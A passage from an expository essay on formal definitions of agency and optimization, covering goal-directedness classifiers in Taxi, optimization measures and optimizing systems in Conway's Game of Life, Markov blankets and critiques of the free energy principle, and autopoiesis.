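They also generated MDPs with random transition probabilities and no guaranteed self-loops. They solved for the optimal policy under each of 10,000 randomly drawn reward functions, and no policy was optimal for more than three of them. If these MDPs also had about a million policies, 10,000 draws from a uniform distribution would give a similar result. The sample is too small to rule out moderate differences, but there is no sign in it that some policies are optimal for many more reward functions than others. When all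 policies are optimal for about equally many, they all score about 1, and the measure can't distinguish agents from anything else. Whether the measure overcomes the objection therefore depends on the structure of the environment.

### The taxi tests

Xu and Rivera then used Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states and six actions, in which a taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger. They trained 50 policies on rewards in about 1% of the states and 50 on rewards in every state. Neural networks learned to tell the two groups apart, with a test loss below 0.2, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

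The classifiers did badly on policies of other kinds. Xu and Rivera took policies that had learned the real taxi task and changed 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings stayed about the same. They then swapped every action in the damaged policies for its opposite, turning north into south and picking up into dropping off, and the ratings still didn't change. They concluded that the classifiers were responding to how often a policy stayed in the same state. In another test, they took working policies and replaced about half of the actions that stayed in the same state with actions that moved to another. The classifiers associated the altered policies with random reward functions even more strongly than they did the originals.

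An earlier post from the project, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, was more optimistic. It used classifiers trained on a different kind of sparse reward and reported that their ratings of damaged policies matched expectations. But the ratings of taxi policies began to fall after about 10,000 rounds of training, although the classifiers' examples had received only 1,000. The post's worrying conclusion was that rating a system might take about as much computation as training it.

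These failures count against the classifiers more than against the ratio they were meant to estimate. Taxi has 6⁵⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and nobody has calculated the true ratio for any of them. Xu and Rivera could therefore check the ratings only against their own intuitions about which policies were goal-directed.

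## Optimization in Conway's Game of Life

Unlike the gridworlds in the earlier experiments, Conway's Game of Life has no part labelled in advance as the agent. It is a cellular automaton on an infinite square grid. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step:

- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive.
- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
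- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

Three live cells in a row form a *blinker*. In one step, the middle cell survives, the end cells die, and the cells above and below the middle come alive, turning the row into a column. The next step turns it back into a row. A *still life* is a pattern that the rules leave unchanged, such as the *block*, a 2-by-2 square of live cells. A *glider* is a five-cell pattern that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Hobbyists have built working computers out of such parts, so Life can in principle run any program.

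### Optimization power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimization by how far an outcome beats chance. One needs a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. *Optimization power*, in bits, is then

log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

Ten cells, each alive or dead, have 1,024 possible arrangements. If someone prefers as few live cells as possible, the best outcome is all ten dead, which scores 10 bits because no other arrangement is as good. An outcome with one live cell scores about 6.5 bits, because 11 arrangements, including that one, are at least as good.

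Yudkowsky noted that any sequence of 30 coin flips counts as 30 bits of optimization for someone who wanted exactly that sequence. An observer should therefore assume a preference only if describing it and the optimizer's power shortens the total description of what happens, and if no description without optimization is better. For example, an observer can describe a coin that always lands heads without assuming that it wants heads. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices is a worked-out version of the same test.

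One reader objected that the measure can mislead because it counts outcomes better than the one that happened. If any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there isn't one, even though a random outcome would score that high only once in 1,024 tries. Another reader complained that the score depends mostly on the size of the problem and ignores the number of attempts. Someone who draws 1,024 random arrangements of the ten cells has a 63% chance of finding the best one, and would score 10 bits for finding it. A third objected that finding the highest of many peaks can score the same as climbing a single hill, though it seems to take more skill. Yudkowsky replied that this is a question about effort, which depends on who is searching, whereas the bits measure only the result.

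A ranking also isn't enough to compare gambles. Suppose there are four possible boards. One system always produces the second best, which scores 1 bit. Another produces the best or the third best with equal probability, for an average of 1.21 bits. But averaging treats the bits as utilities, and someone with the same ranking could reasonably prefer the first system.

In Life, the rules alone can produce a positive score, without anything that anyone would call an optimizer. *Measuring the Computational Power of Finite Patches of Cellular Automata* (Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv, 2026) goes through all 65,536 states of a 4-by-4 patch whose edges wrap around. Only 17,879 of them can follow another state. If the preference ordering puts those states first, every starting state scores 1.87 bits after one step.

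### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad *basin of attraction* to a much smaller *target set*, even if something disturbs it along the way. The system includes whatever does the optimizing. A ball in a valley is a weak example, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, but a barrier can stop it. Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

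Yudkowsky's definition measures how improbable the result was, while Flint's requires that the system would still have got there after a disturbance. The researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that some definitions make a bottle cap an optimizer, since it keeps water in a small part of the available space. Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the basin and the target set are both "water in the bottle", and a molecule placed outside doesn't go back in.

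Flint's main computational example is a short program that finds √2 by moving an estimate x downhill on the function (x² − 2)². The program can still find √2 if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running. Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, but the published code's basin is smaller. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.004(x² − 2), so an estimate of −1 leads to −√2, and an estimate of zero stays at zero. An estimate of 30 jumps to about −78 and then grows without limit. The program reliably reaches √2 only from estimates between about 0 and 15.9. It is still an optimizing system by Flint's definition, but it is less robust than it would be with the larger basin.

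Besides robustness, Flint proposes comparing optimizing systems by duality and retargetability. *Duality* is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. The division is clear for a robot moving a vase but not for a growing tree. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells can make it move the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change to a valley makes the ball settle in another place.

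### Definitions over patterns, contexts and properties

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), the AI safety researchers Krakovna and Kumar define robustness and retargetability precisely enough to apply them to Life. They call any state of the grid a *pattern*. The possible agent is a pattern p with finitely many live cells, and its surroundings, the *context* c, are another pattern. A *mask* marks the cells where p replaces c. By default, the mask covers the live cells of p and every cell touching them. The combined board then evolves by the ordinary rules.

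A *property* P is a set of boards, and a run *achieves* P if it ever reaches one of them. The definition of robustness is:

p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the run that starts with p placed in c achieves P.

The larger C is and the smaller P is, the more p looks like an optimizing system. For a fixed P, the basin of attraction is the largest C that works. For a fixed C, the *minimal property* is the smallest P that works, and it is like a goal inferred from behaviour. A pattern is *retargetable* for a set of goals if there is one set of contexts in which, for each goal, some small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal.

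Krakovna and Kumar argued for all their examples in words and reported no simulations. They classed the block with the bottle cap and the glider with the satellite, so neither is an optimizing system. Their example of an optimizing system was the *eater*, a small still life that can absorb a glider and return to its original shape. When the only other patterns on the board are gliders heading for the eater, only the eater remains at the end. They also imagined a mobile eater that searches for other patterns, corresponding to the ball with a robot, but had no such pattern to test.

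For retargetability they used a *glider gun*, which fires a stream of gliders. Rotating the gun sends the gliders into a different quarter of the grid. The rotation is a small change when measured by description length but a large one when measured by cell count, since nearly every cell of the gun moves. Their other example was a Turing machine, a simple general-purpose computer, built in Life. Changing its input changes its output. This also makes it fragile, because a context that alters the input alters the output too, and they suggested that robustness and retargetability may often conflict in this way.

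The post originally stated that an eater absorbs any spaceship (moving pattern) that travels towards it, a mistake that a simulation would have revealed. A reader objected that an eater absorbs only gliders, only along a particular diagonal, and perhaps only if they arrive in the right phase of their four-step cycle. The authors changed "spaceships" to "gliders" but left out the diagonal, so the published claim is still too broad.

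The choice of contexts also restricts which disturbances the definition covers. Flint allows someone to change a system from outside while it is running. Krakovna and Kumar vary only the starting board, though a context can include a glider that will hit the pattern later. They accept that some outside interventions cannot be reproduced this way. For example, an experimenter can put the 4-by-4 patch into any of the 47,657 states that never follow another state, which nothing inside the patch could do.

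### A complete check of the block

If any one of the block's four cells dies, the block recovers at the next step. The empty corner has exactly three live neighbours, so it comes back to life, and the other three cells survive because each has two live neighbours.

Twelve dead cells touch the block. If one of the four at the corners comes alive, the nearest cell of the block has four live neighbours and dies, the added cell dies too, and two new cells come alive beside them. This leaves a *boat*, a five-cell still life, so the block never returns. If the added cell is one of the eight along the sides, the pattern disappears in four steps.

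The default mask rules out all sixteen of these disturbances, because it covers the block and the cells touching it. The nearest cells where the contexts can differ form a ring of 20 just outside the mask. A live cell there has no live neighbours and dies in the next step, but it can cause a birth next to the block in that same step. These 20 cases and the first sixteen cover every change to a single cell in the 6-by-6 square centred on the block.

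| Single change | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a cell of the block | 4 | Block, after 1 step |
| Add a cell touching a corner | 4 | Boat, after 1 step |
| Add a cell touching a side | 8 | Empty grid, after 4 steps |
| Outer ring, directly opposite a side | 8 | Beehive (a six-cell still life), after 2 steps |
| Outer ring, next to a corner of the ring | 8 | Empty grid, after 5 steps |
| Outer ring, at a corner | 4 | Block, after 1 step |

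A single live cell further away dies without affecting the block. The block's robustness for the target "a block and nothing else" therefore depends entirely on which disturbances are permitted. It always recovers from deletions, never recovers from additions that touch it, and recovers from 4 of the 20 additions in the outer ring.

The table also shows a problem with the definition. If C contains only the eight outer-ring contexts that empty the grid, the block is robust for the empty grid within C, and the empty grid is the smallest possible target. Yet nobody would describe the block as trying to destroy itself. An experimenter who can choose the contexts to suit the target can make almost anything look like an optimizing system, much as one who can choose the utility function can make any behaviour look goal-directed. Using large, natural sets of contexts would help, but judging whether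 a set is large requires the measure of size that Krakovna and Kumar left open.

"Achieves" is a weak requirement too. A run that starts with a block achieves the property "there is a block on the board", even if the block is about to vanish. The post mentions a stronger version that requires the run to eventually reach P and stay there.

A commenter on the post asked whether anybody had studied how Life patterns fare in a range of contexts. Cika, Cohen and colleagues had done something close to this a year earlier in *Resilient Life* (2020). They added or deleted one or two cells in a large number of patterns and recorded whether each pattern recovered. Few patterns were resilient. No still life was the most resilient to more than one kind of disturbance, so the block's uneven performance is not unusual. Patterns with about half their cells alive seemed to do better, while symmetry didn't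 help. They also scored how much the disturbed pattern overlapped with the original, and still lifes that ranked high on one score rarely ranked high on the others.

A reader who had built Life patterns added that nobody knew of a pattern that recovers no matter which single cell is changed. The empty grid does recover, which was already a problem for the definition.

### The empty grid and the glider

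Krakovna and Kumar at first listed the empty grid as an optimizing system. Its only target is the empty board, and the grid returns to it after someone adds a few scattered live cells. In the comments, they described its basin as all boards with no group of more than three live cells. That is too broad, because a blinker is a group of three live cells that never dies.

They then noticed a worse problem. Stray cells also die in the empty space around every finite pattern. If this makes the empty grid an optimizing system, then every finite pattern is one too, including the block. They found this uninteresting and removed the example.

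One reader accepted that a large board can contain several independent optimizing systems, such as an eater in one place and a dying cell far away, and that each can be analysed separately. *Defining optimization* similarly lists very simple attractors among its difficult cases. Most definitions count them as optimization, although people usually care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive.

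The formal definition suggests another answer, which is to run each context with and without the pattern and credit the pattern only with the difference. The empty pattern has no live cells, so its default mask covers nothing and placing it in a context changes nothing. Any success is therefore due to the context. If the target is a board without gliders, an eater in a glider's path gets credit, because the glider would otherwise travel forever. An empty grid or a distant block gets no credit for the death of a stray cell that would have died anyway. This comparison would need a rule for what to put in the pattern's place, but it would at least exclude the empty pattern, which had to be removed by hand.

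Another difficulty is that patterns can move. A glider soon leaves the cells that the mask used to pick it out, and other patterns may merge with their surroundings. When a reader asked whether the mask follows the agent, the authors answered that it applies only when one sets up the starting board. Finding the agent again later would need a reverse operation, which they hadn't worked out. One can therefore use the definition to check whether the board reached a target, but not whether the agent was still there when it did. For a glider in an otherwise empty grid, they made the target "a glider in any position", which avoids having to track it. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* treats a glider as one individual, but whether it counts as one is a separate question.

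The comparison with a satellite also leaves out a glider's ability to stay ahead of what is behind it. If distance is counted as horizontal plus vertical cells, a glider covers two cells every four generations, and no pattern can spread into empty space faster than that. (Some spaceships do travel faster along a row or column.) So nothing that starts far enough behind a glider on its diagonal can catch it, although collisions with objects in front of it can easily destroy it.

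### Can a small region steer the whole grid?

Flint had asked a more ambitious question a few months before Krakovna and Kumar's post, in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (2021). Someone chooses the starting state of a 10²⁰-by-10²⁰ square in one corner of a grid with 10³⁰ rows and 10³⁰ columns. The square covers only one part in 10²⁰ of the grid, and the other cells start at random. Flint asked whether the choice of starting state for the square can make the whole grid resemble a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps.

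A reader quickly showed that the pattern can't always succeed. If the opposite corner contains the same pattern rotated by 180 degrees and the rest of the board is empty, the board keeps that symmetry forever, and a smiley face doesn't have it. Flint therefore changed the requirement to success on at least 99% of random starts, though an appendix requires only 1%. A random start is unlikely to contain a competing machine, because a particular pattern of n cells has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of appearing at any given place. A grid of 10⁶⁰ cells should therefore contain most patterns up to about 14 by 14, which is far too small for such a machine.

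Flint thought that building an AI inside the square might be one way to succeed, and hypothesised that anything able to do it would have to perceive, think and act in a recognisably AI-like way. Several readers disagreed. The random region soon settles into *ash*, a scattering of small still lifes and oscillators that looks statistically the same everywhere. If any method can clear ash, its inventor could write it into the starting pattern as a fixed routine, and the pattern wouldn't need to learn anything. This objection to the hypothesis seems right to me, but it leaves the question itself open.

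Building the smiley face is the easier half of the job. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* describes a design, completed in November 2022, in which 15 gliders in an otherwise empty grid can produce any pattern that gliders can build. *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled* (2022) reports a still life that no collision of gliders can produce, but a smiley face only has to look right from a distance, so its maker can avoid using such patterns.

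Clearing the ash is harder, and hobbyists have tested it by simulation. In the forum thread *Life inside the game of life*, one hobbyist filled a long diagonal strip with random cells, let it settle, and fired gliders into it from a fixed point. Gliders sent every 200 or 1,000 steps cleared a narrow path, in some runs 10,000 cells long. Lengthening the path by one cell took about 20 gliders when they were sent every 200 steps. Gliders sent every 30 or 100 steps seemed not to work. Alternating between two neighbouring lanes to widen the path looked promising at first but seemed to fail when run for longer. Sometimes the ash also formed an eater, which blocked the stream. The experimenter ran no statistical tests and warned that chance alone could change the length of a path by hundreds of cells.

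After Flint's essay appeared, a reader tried firing gliders along twenty adjacent lanes, and the ash built up instead of clearing. By October 2021 other experiments had gone better. Dave Greene, co-author of a book on Life, wrote in the essay's comments that a workable cleaning mechanism looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. He thought it might be reliable enough for a very slow smiley-face builder to succeed more than 99% of the time.

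Nobody has yet made a builder that can clear ash. In summer 2026 a contributor to the forum thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas* was still looking for groups of spaceships that could do the clearing. The builder would also have to survive whatever came back at it from the ash. *Problem*, a page on the hobbyists' LifeWiki, still lists as open whether any pattern can absorb a single glider, whichever direction it comes from, and carry on unaffected.

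## Looking for Markov blankets in simulated particles and linear systems

Krakovna and Kumar had to pick out a pattern with a mask before they could ask whether it was an optimizing system. Other theorists have tried to find an agent's boundary from the statistics of the whole system, using *Markov blankets*. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside the boundary independent of what is outside it. In terms of mutual information, I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0.

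The term "Markov blanket" comes from Judea Pearl's work on networks without loops, in which arrows show which variables influence which. In such a network, a variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables that influence it), its children (the variables it influences) and its children's other parents. The other parents are included because, once an effect is known, learning about one of its causes can change how likely another is. If rain and a sprinkler can both wet a lawn, someone who sees the wet lawn and then learns that the sprinkler was on has less reason to think it rained.

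*Multiscale integration* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2021) gives the cell membrane as an example of a Markov blanket. The outside of a cell affects the inside only through the membrane, which the cell must maintain to stay alive. A Markov blanket therefore looked like a general account of what separates a living thing from its surroundings.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston divides the blanket into *sensory* variables, which respond to the outside and aren't directly influenced by the inside, and *active* variables, which respond to the inside and aren't directly influenced by the outside. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he claimed that short-range forces make blankets almost inevitable, because distant things can't influence each other directly and whatever lies between them forms a blanket. He also claimed that anything with a blanket will appear to infer what is happening outside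 it.

The second claim relies on *variational free energy*:

F = −log p(s, a, λ) + D( q(ψ | λ) ‖ p(ψ | s, a, λ) )

Here s, a, λ and ψ are the sensory, active, internal and external variables, and p gives the probability of each state once the system's statistics have stopped changing. The distribution q is a belief about the external variables that the internal variables supposedly encode. The first term is large when the system is in an improbable state, and the second is large when the belief is wrong. According to Friston's *free energy principle*, the internal and active variables tend to move in the direction that lowers F, so the system seems to correct its beliefs and keep itself in familiar states.

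### The simulated soup

To support the argument, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles. Each particle has a position and velocity in the plane and three variables that represent its chemistry. The chemistry follows the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, and responds to the average chemistry of all particles within a distance of 1. Particles repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other weakly if their third chemical variables agree. Friction slows them, and another force pulls them towards the centre. A third of the particles, picked at random, are "closed", so they can't influence the chemistry of others.

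The program added random noise and advanced the soup in steps of 1/512 of a second for 2,048 simulated seconds. Some settings produced a gas, a crystal or unpredictable explosions. With most, the particles settled into a clump and jostled each other gently. Friston then looked for a blanket in four steps:

1. Build a matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j if particle j influenced particle i at any time in the last 256 seconds, and a 0 otherwise.
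2. Calculate B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA. For any chosen set of particles, A picks out the children, Aᵀ the parents, and AᵀA the parents of the children.
3. Find the principal eigenvector of B. This gives each particle a score, which is high if B links it to many other high-scoring particles. The eight particles with the highest scores are the inside.
4. Use B to find the particles linked to those eight. They are the blanket. Those that the outside influences are sensory, and the rest are active.

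In the published run, eight particles were inside, 82 were outside, and the remaining 38 formed the blanket. The inside particles sat close together, surrounded by the blanket. The active particles lay beneath the sensory ones, which reminded Friston of the skeleton that supports a cell's membrane.

Friston next tested whether the inside carried information about the outside, by predicting the movement of each outside particle from the chemistry of the inside ones. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the outside movements reversed in time. Five of the 82 real scores were higher than every control score. Friston put the probability of this by chance at 0.00052, which seems too low. If the real and reversed analyses were equivalent, the top five of all 164 scores would all come from the real one about 3% of the time, even if the particles moved independently. The predictions could also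 use the inside's chemistry from up to 16 seconds after a movement, so a good prediction might reflect the inside's reaction to that movement.

One would also expect some dependence between inside and outside in any clump of interacting particles. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, accept the simulation but read it this way, treating what Friston calls inference as a natural consequence of ordinary mechanical and electrochemical interactions.

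In the last test, Friston "lesioned" the inside, the sensory particles or the active particles by making them closed. The structure survived for another 512 seconds without a lesion but fell apart with any of the three. Friston took this as evidence of autopoiesis, a system's continual production of its own components and boundary. But closed particles also drifted to the edge of the soup in the original run, and none ended up inside. The lesioned particles may have left the middle because closed particles do so anyway. Closing a similar number of particles elsewhere in the clump would have been a useful comparison.

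### A method that always finds a blanket

Biehl objects that the method returns exactly one blanketed object at every moment, whatever the particles are doing. Every list of 128 scores has eight highest entries, so the method would find an inside in a thin gas just as it does in the clump. The number eight is also arbitrary. At most, the method could show that the chosen eight particles had not interacted with anything, in which case their blanket would be empty.

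Friston recognised that a system can have many blankets, since an animal's blanket encloses those of its organs and cells. The paper suggests that living things might be those whose blankets have low entropy. Because a stone also has low entropy, Friston added that living things must also move among their states. The simulation did not test either condition.

Biehl also objects that the method can't reliably identify the same object over time. If the links in one cluster weaken while those in another grow stronger, entirely different particles can end up with the eight highest scores, and the calculation would treat them as a later stage of the same object. The method also has no rule for deciding which object is which after two collide. Biehl's own definition of an individual avoids the problem by evaluating patterns that already extend through time.

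A more basic problem is that the matrix A records which particles came close enough to influence each other, whereas a Markov blanket is defined by statistical independence. Pearl's rule connects the two in networks without loops, where each variable takes a single value. In a soup, every particle keeps changing in response to its neighbours, so the rule does not apply to the particles' states at a single moment.

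### Three variables in a row

Three variables are enough to show this. Let x₃ drive x₂, and let x₂ drive x₁:

dx₃ = −x₃ dt + √2 dW₃
dx₂ = (−x₂ + x₃) dt + √2 dW₂
dx₁ = (−x₁ + x₂) dt + √2 dW₁

Each variable decays at rate 1, each coupling has strength 1, and the W terms are independent random noise. The variables x₁ and x₃ never influence each other directly. If x₁ is the inside and x₃ the outside, x₂ is the blanket according to the matrix B.

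After a while, the variances and covariances stop changing, so one can find them by setting their rates of change to zero. The covariance of x₂ and x₃, for example, changes at a rate of −2 Cov(x₂, x₃) + Var(x₃). Since Var(x₃) = 1, the covariance is 1/2. In the same way, Var(x₂) = 3/2, Cov(x₁, x₃) = 1/4 and Cov(x₁, x₂) = 7/8. All the variables are Gaussian, so the covariance of x₁ and x₃ for someone who knows x₂ is

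1/4 − (7/8 × 1/2) / (3/2) = 1/4 − 7/24 = −1/24

This is not zero, so x₂ is not a Markov blanket. It is nonzero because x₁ depends on earlier values of x₂. If x₁ is high, x₂ was probably high a moment ago, so less influence from x₃ is needed to explain the present value of x₂. High earlier values of x₂ also suggest high earlier values of x₃, which has the opposite effect, but here the first effect is slightly stronger.

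If the influences instead run both ways with strength 1/2, x₂ is an exact blanket. The covariance of x₁ and x₃ is 1/2, each has a covariance of 1 with x₂, and x₂ has a variance of 2, so the covariance of x₁ and x₃ given x₂ is 1/2 − (1 × 1)/2 = 0. The strength can't be 1 here because the variables would amplify each other without limit; there is a steady state only if the strength is below about 0.71. Weaker coupling alone doesn't explain the difference, because one-way coupling of strength 1/2 leaves a conditional covariance of −1/288.

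A blanket can also exist where the causal diagram has none. In the original one-way chain, suppose x₃ also influences x₁ directly, with strength 1/8. This influence cancels the −1/24 exactly, so x₂ is a perfect blanket between x₁ and x₃ even though they are directly coupled.

### The linear counterexamples

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, also proved that neither a lack of direct influence nor a Markov blanket implies the other, for systems with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. In their first example, every influence that Friston's scheme permits has strength −2/3 and the others are absent, but inside and outside still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the blanket. In their second, the permitted influences have strength −1/2 and the four forbidden ones about −0.08, yet inside and outside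 are exactly independent given the blanket. Different papers on the free energy principle had used one condition or the other as the definition.

They then assumed both conditions and checked the claim about inference. In one counterexample, the active variable drives the external one, while the sensory and internal variables are isolated and only fluctuate. The conditions hold, but the internal variable isn't connected to anything it could encode beliefs about. When the active variable changes, the likely state of the external variable changes too, and a belief that depends only on the internal variable can't change with it. The equation Friston derived for the active variable is therefore false in this system.

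In another example, the four variables form a chain with symmetric coupling of strength 1/2. Here the equations hold even if the belief is wrong. Suppose the "belief" is that the external variable is near 10, whatever the value of the internal variable. When the sensory variable is 0, the external variable is centred on 0, and the KL divergence between the belief and the truth is 50 nats. The equations still hold because they contain only the slope of this divergence with respect to the active and internal variables, and that slope is zero. The belief can be made arbitrarily wrong in the same way. Biehl and colleagues concluded that the internal variables need not appear to have inferred anything, though they left open whether the theory could be repaired.

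In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) asked how common suitable systems are. They studied linear systems with weak coupling and expanded the statistics in powers of the coupling strength. To first order, Friston's arrangement always has a blanket. At second order, inside and outside become dependent whenever a blanket variable influences both, unless several such terms cancel. In the three-variable example, reversing the arrow between x₃ and x₂, so that x₂ drives both of its neighbours, raises the leftover covariance from −1/24 to +1/4. Both neighbours then depend on past values of x₂, which its present value doesn't fully determine.

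The theory also restricts *solenoidal flow*, the part of a system's motion that circulates among equally probable states. The symmetric three-variable chain has no circulation, but the one-way chain does. Aguilera and colleagues found that removing all circulation between the external, sensory, active and internal variables requires symmetric coupling between them. That would be a strange requirement for a living thing, because its senses and actions usually affect the two sides of its boundary differently.

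Their last objection applies even to systems that meet every requirement. The free energy argument concerns the average flow of the outside, which is its average velocity over all the times the blanket is in a particular state. Some papers treat this as describing how the most likely outside state changes over time. In the symmetric three-variable chain, the most likely value of x₃ is always x₂/2, so that value changes whenever x₂ does. But the average flow of x₃ given x₂ is −x₂/2 + x₂/2 = 0, which would mean that the most likely value never changes. Aguilera and colleagues simulated larger systems with couplings of ±0.1, and the two quantities soon diverged. In one of their two-variable examples, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it.

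### The replies

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied that some of Biehl and colleagues' observations "are correct and none confound the FEP" (free energy principle). They conceded that early versions of the theory had left an assumption unstated. The theory applies only to systems with both a lack of direct influence and a Markov blanket, and they restricted it further to systems whose circulation doesn't link the internal and active variables to the external and sensory ones.

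The new restrictions exclude the example with the isolated internal variable, but they also give up much of the original 2013 claim that short-range forces make blankets almost inevitable. One now has to check for a blanket separately. The chain with the arbitrarily wrong belief still satisfies the restrictions. Friston and colleagues called the chain result unremarkable in itself and used it to distinguish exact from approximate inference, but a belief that can be wrong by any amount is a poor approximation.

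In newer versions of the theory, the belief depends on the most likely internal state given the blanket's state, rather than the actual one. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to this version. But anyone who knows the blanket's state can calculate the most likely internal state, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the internal state.

The critique by Aguilera and colleagues drew several replies. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, acknowledged an ambiguity in earlier papers about how the most likely state flows, but argued that the critics had misunderstood the relation between surprise and free energy. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out exactly when a lack of direct influence produces a blanket. In linear systems, it always produces one if the circulation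 never links two different variables. It can also produce one in other cases, if certain products of circulation and statistical dependence add up to zero.

Heins and Da Costa also disputed that blankets are rare, since this depends on which systems one counts. If each variable circulates with only a few others and depends statistically on only a few others, the relevant products are nearly always zero in a large system. The second assumption is close to the conclusion, though, because two variables count as statistically dependent here only if they remain dependent once all the others are known. The argument therefore starts by assuming that most pairs of variables are independent given the rest. Heins and Da Costa left the question of whether realistic models have this kind of locality to future work.

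*On Bayesian mechanics*, a later defence of the theory, reports that for a very broad class of systems, the probability of finding an approximate blanket approaches 1 as the system grows.

Approximate blankets may be good enough for many purposes. In the one-way chain, x₁ and x₃ share 0.024 bits of information, and knowing x₂ reduces this to 0.001 bits. But a definition that allows some remaining dependence needs a threshold, and very weakly coupled variables would meet it even if nothing separated them. Having an approximate blanket also becomes weaker evidence that a system is an agent as more systems turn out to have one.

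### Blankets that move

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, accept that a lack of direct influence doesn't generally produce a blanket in the steady-state distribution, and define blankets over whole paths instead. In the one-way chain, somebody who knows the entire history of x₂ learns nothing more about x₃ from x₁. The leftover dependence came from traces of x₂'s past, which the observer now knows. On this definition, independent noise and a lack of direct influence guarantee a blanket.

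Their algorithm starts from observations of many small components, such as the positions of particles, and fits a model with two kinds of hidden variables. One kind summarises the behaviour of the object, its boundary and its environment in a few numbers each. The other kind labels each component as part of the inside, the boundary or the environment, and these labels can change over time. The algorithm fits the model by *variational Bayesian expectation maximization*, which alternates between estimating the hidden variables and adjusting the rules that govern them. It favours divisions of the system that make the overall dynamics simple.

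Beck and Ramstead tested it on Newton's cradle (a row of hanging balls that pass on an impact), a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor and a simulated cell. They report that it labelled the components correctly in all four. The fuse is a good test of moving labels because the flame travels along it while the material stays in place. Friston wrote in 2013 that a candle flame can't have a Markov blanket, since gas molecules leave its surface almost at once. Beck and Ramstead think this conclusion comes from wrongly assuming that a blanket always consists of the same components.

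This partly answers Biehl's objection about time. The model includes a rule for how labels change, so a later boundary is connected to an earlier one by more than having the next highest scores. The rule may not settle a collision between two similar objects, though, and none of the four test systems clearly involves one.

The objection that the method always finds something is harder to answer. The model assumes blanket structure, so a successful fit doesn't show that the blanket exists independently of the model. One could compare the fit with that of a model without a boundary, much as Orseau and colleagues compare agents with devices. People already had a clear idea of what the objects were in the four test systems, and agreement with human intuition was one of the stated aims.

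Even a correctly detected blanket doesn't identify an agent. Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket only marks a possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts. One can calculate a policy for the object from the statistics of a boundary, but the same statistics also give a policy for the environment. A further criterion is needed to determine which side, if either, is the agent.

### Boundaries in alignment theory

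Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses a related idea to describe the boundaries of living systems, from cells to people and institutions. Critch treats these boundaries as approximate Markov blankets with a direction in time, and suggests that part of the alignment problem is getting AI systems to respect them. The inward leak through such a boundary is the information that the present state of the outside adds about the next state of the inside, beyond what the present states of the inside and boundary already provide.

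With x₂ as the boundary in the one-way chain, the leak from x₃ to x₁ is about 0.02 bits if the next state is one unit of time later. In that time, x₃ can change x₂, which can then change x₁. If the next state is a tenth of a unit later, the leak is about 0.00007 bits, and it approaches zero as the step shrinks. The experimenter's choice of time step therefore affects how close x₂ comes to being a perfect boundary.

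## The 1974 simulation of a self-maintaining cell and its later reconstruction

The definition of a Markov blanket doesn't require a system to make its own boundary, but the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that a living system must do so. They called this self-production *autopoiesis*, the property that Friston claimed to find in the simulated soup. A cell makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that make those molecules. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) gives a car factory as an example of a system that is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than factories.

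In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a definition and a simulation of an autopoietic system in *Autopoiesis*. They define such a system as a network of processes whose products take part in the same network and make it a distinct unit in the space where they exist. The system can be made of any material. Because something has to exist as a unit before it can reproduce, they leave reproduction and evolution out of the definition, which means that a sterile mule counts as alive.

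They also claim that autopoiesis explains autonomy. Within limits, an autopoietic system responds to disturbances by rebuilding itself, and it falls apart if its network of production breaks down. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) point out in *Autonomy* that artificial life researchers have no agreed definition of the term. Autopoiesis appeals to these researchers because it gives them a concrete minimum that a system can meet without a brain or a goal. But being autopoietic doesn't determine how much disturbance a system can survive. von Kamp (2002) notes in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry* that a system with several ways of making each component can withstand more than a system with only one, though both are autopoietic.

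### The model

The simulated world is a square grid containing many *substrate* particles and one or more *catalysts*. A third kind of particle, the *link*, appears only through the rules:

- Production: a catalyst beside two adjacent substrate particles turns them into one link, leaving a hole where the other particle was. Each catalyst makes at most one link per step.
- Bonding: neighbouring links bond. A link can have two bonds at most, and they must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Links therefore form unbranched chains, which can close into a ring.
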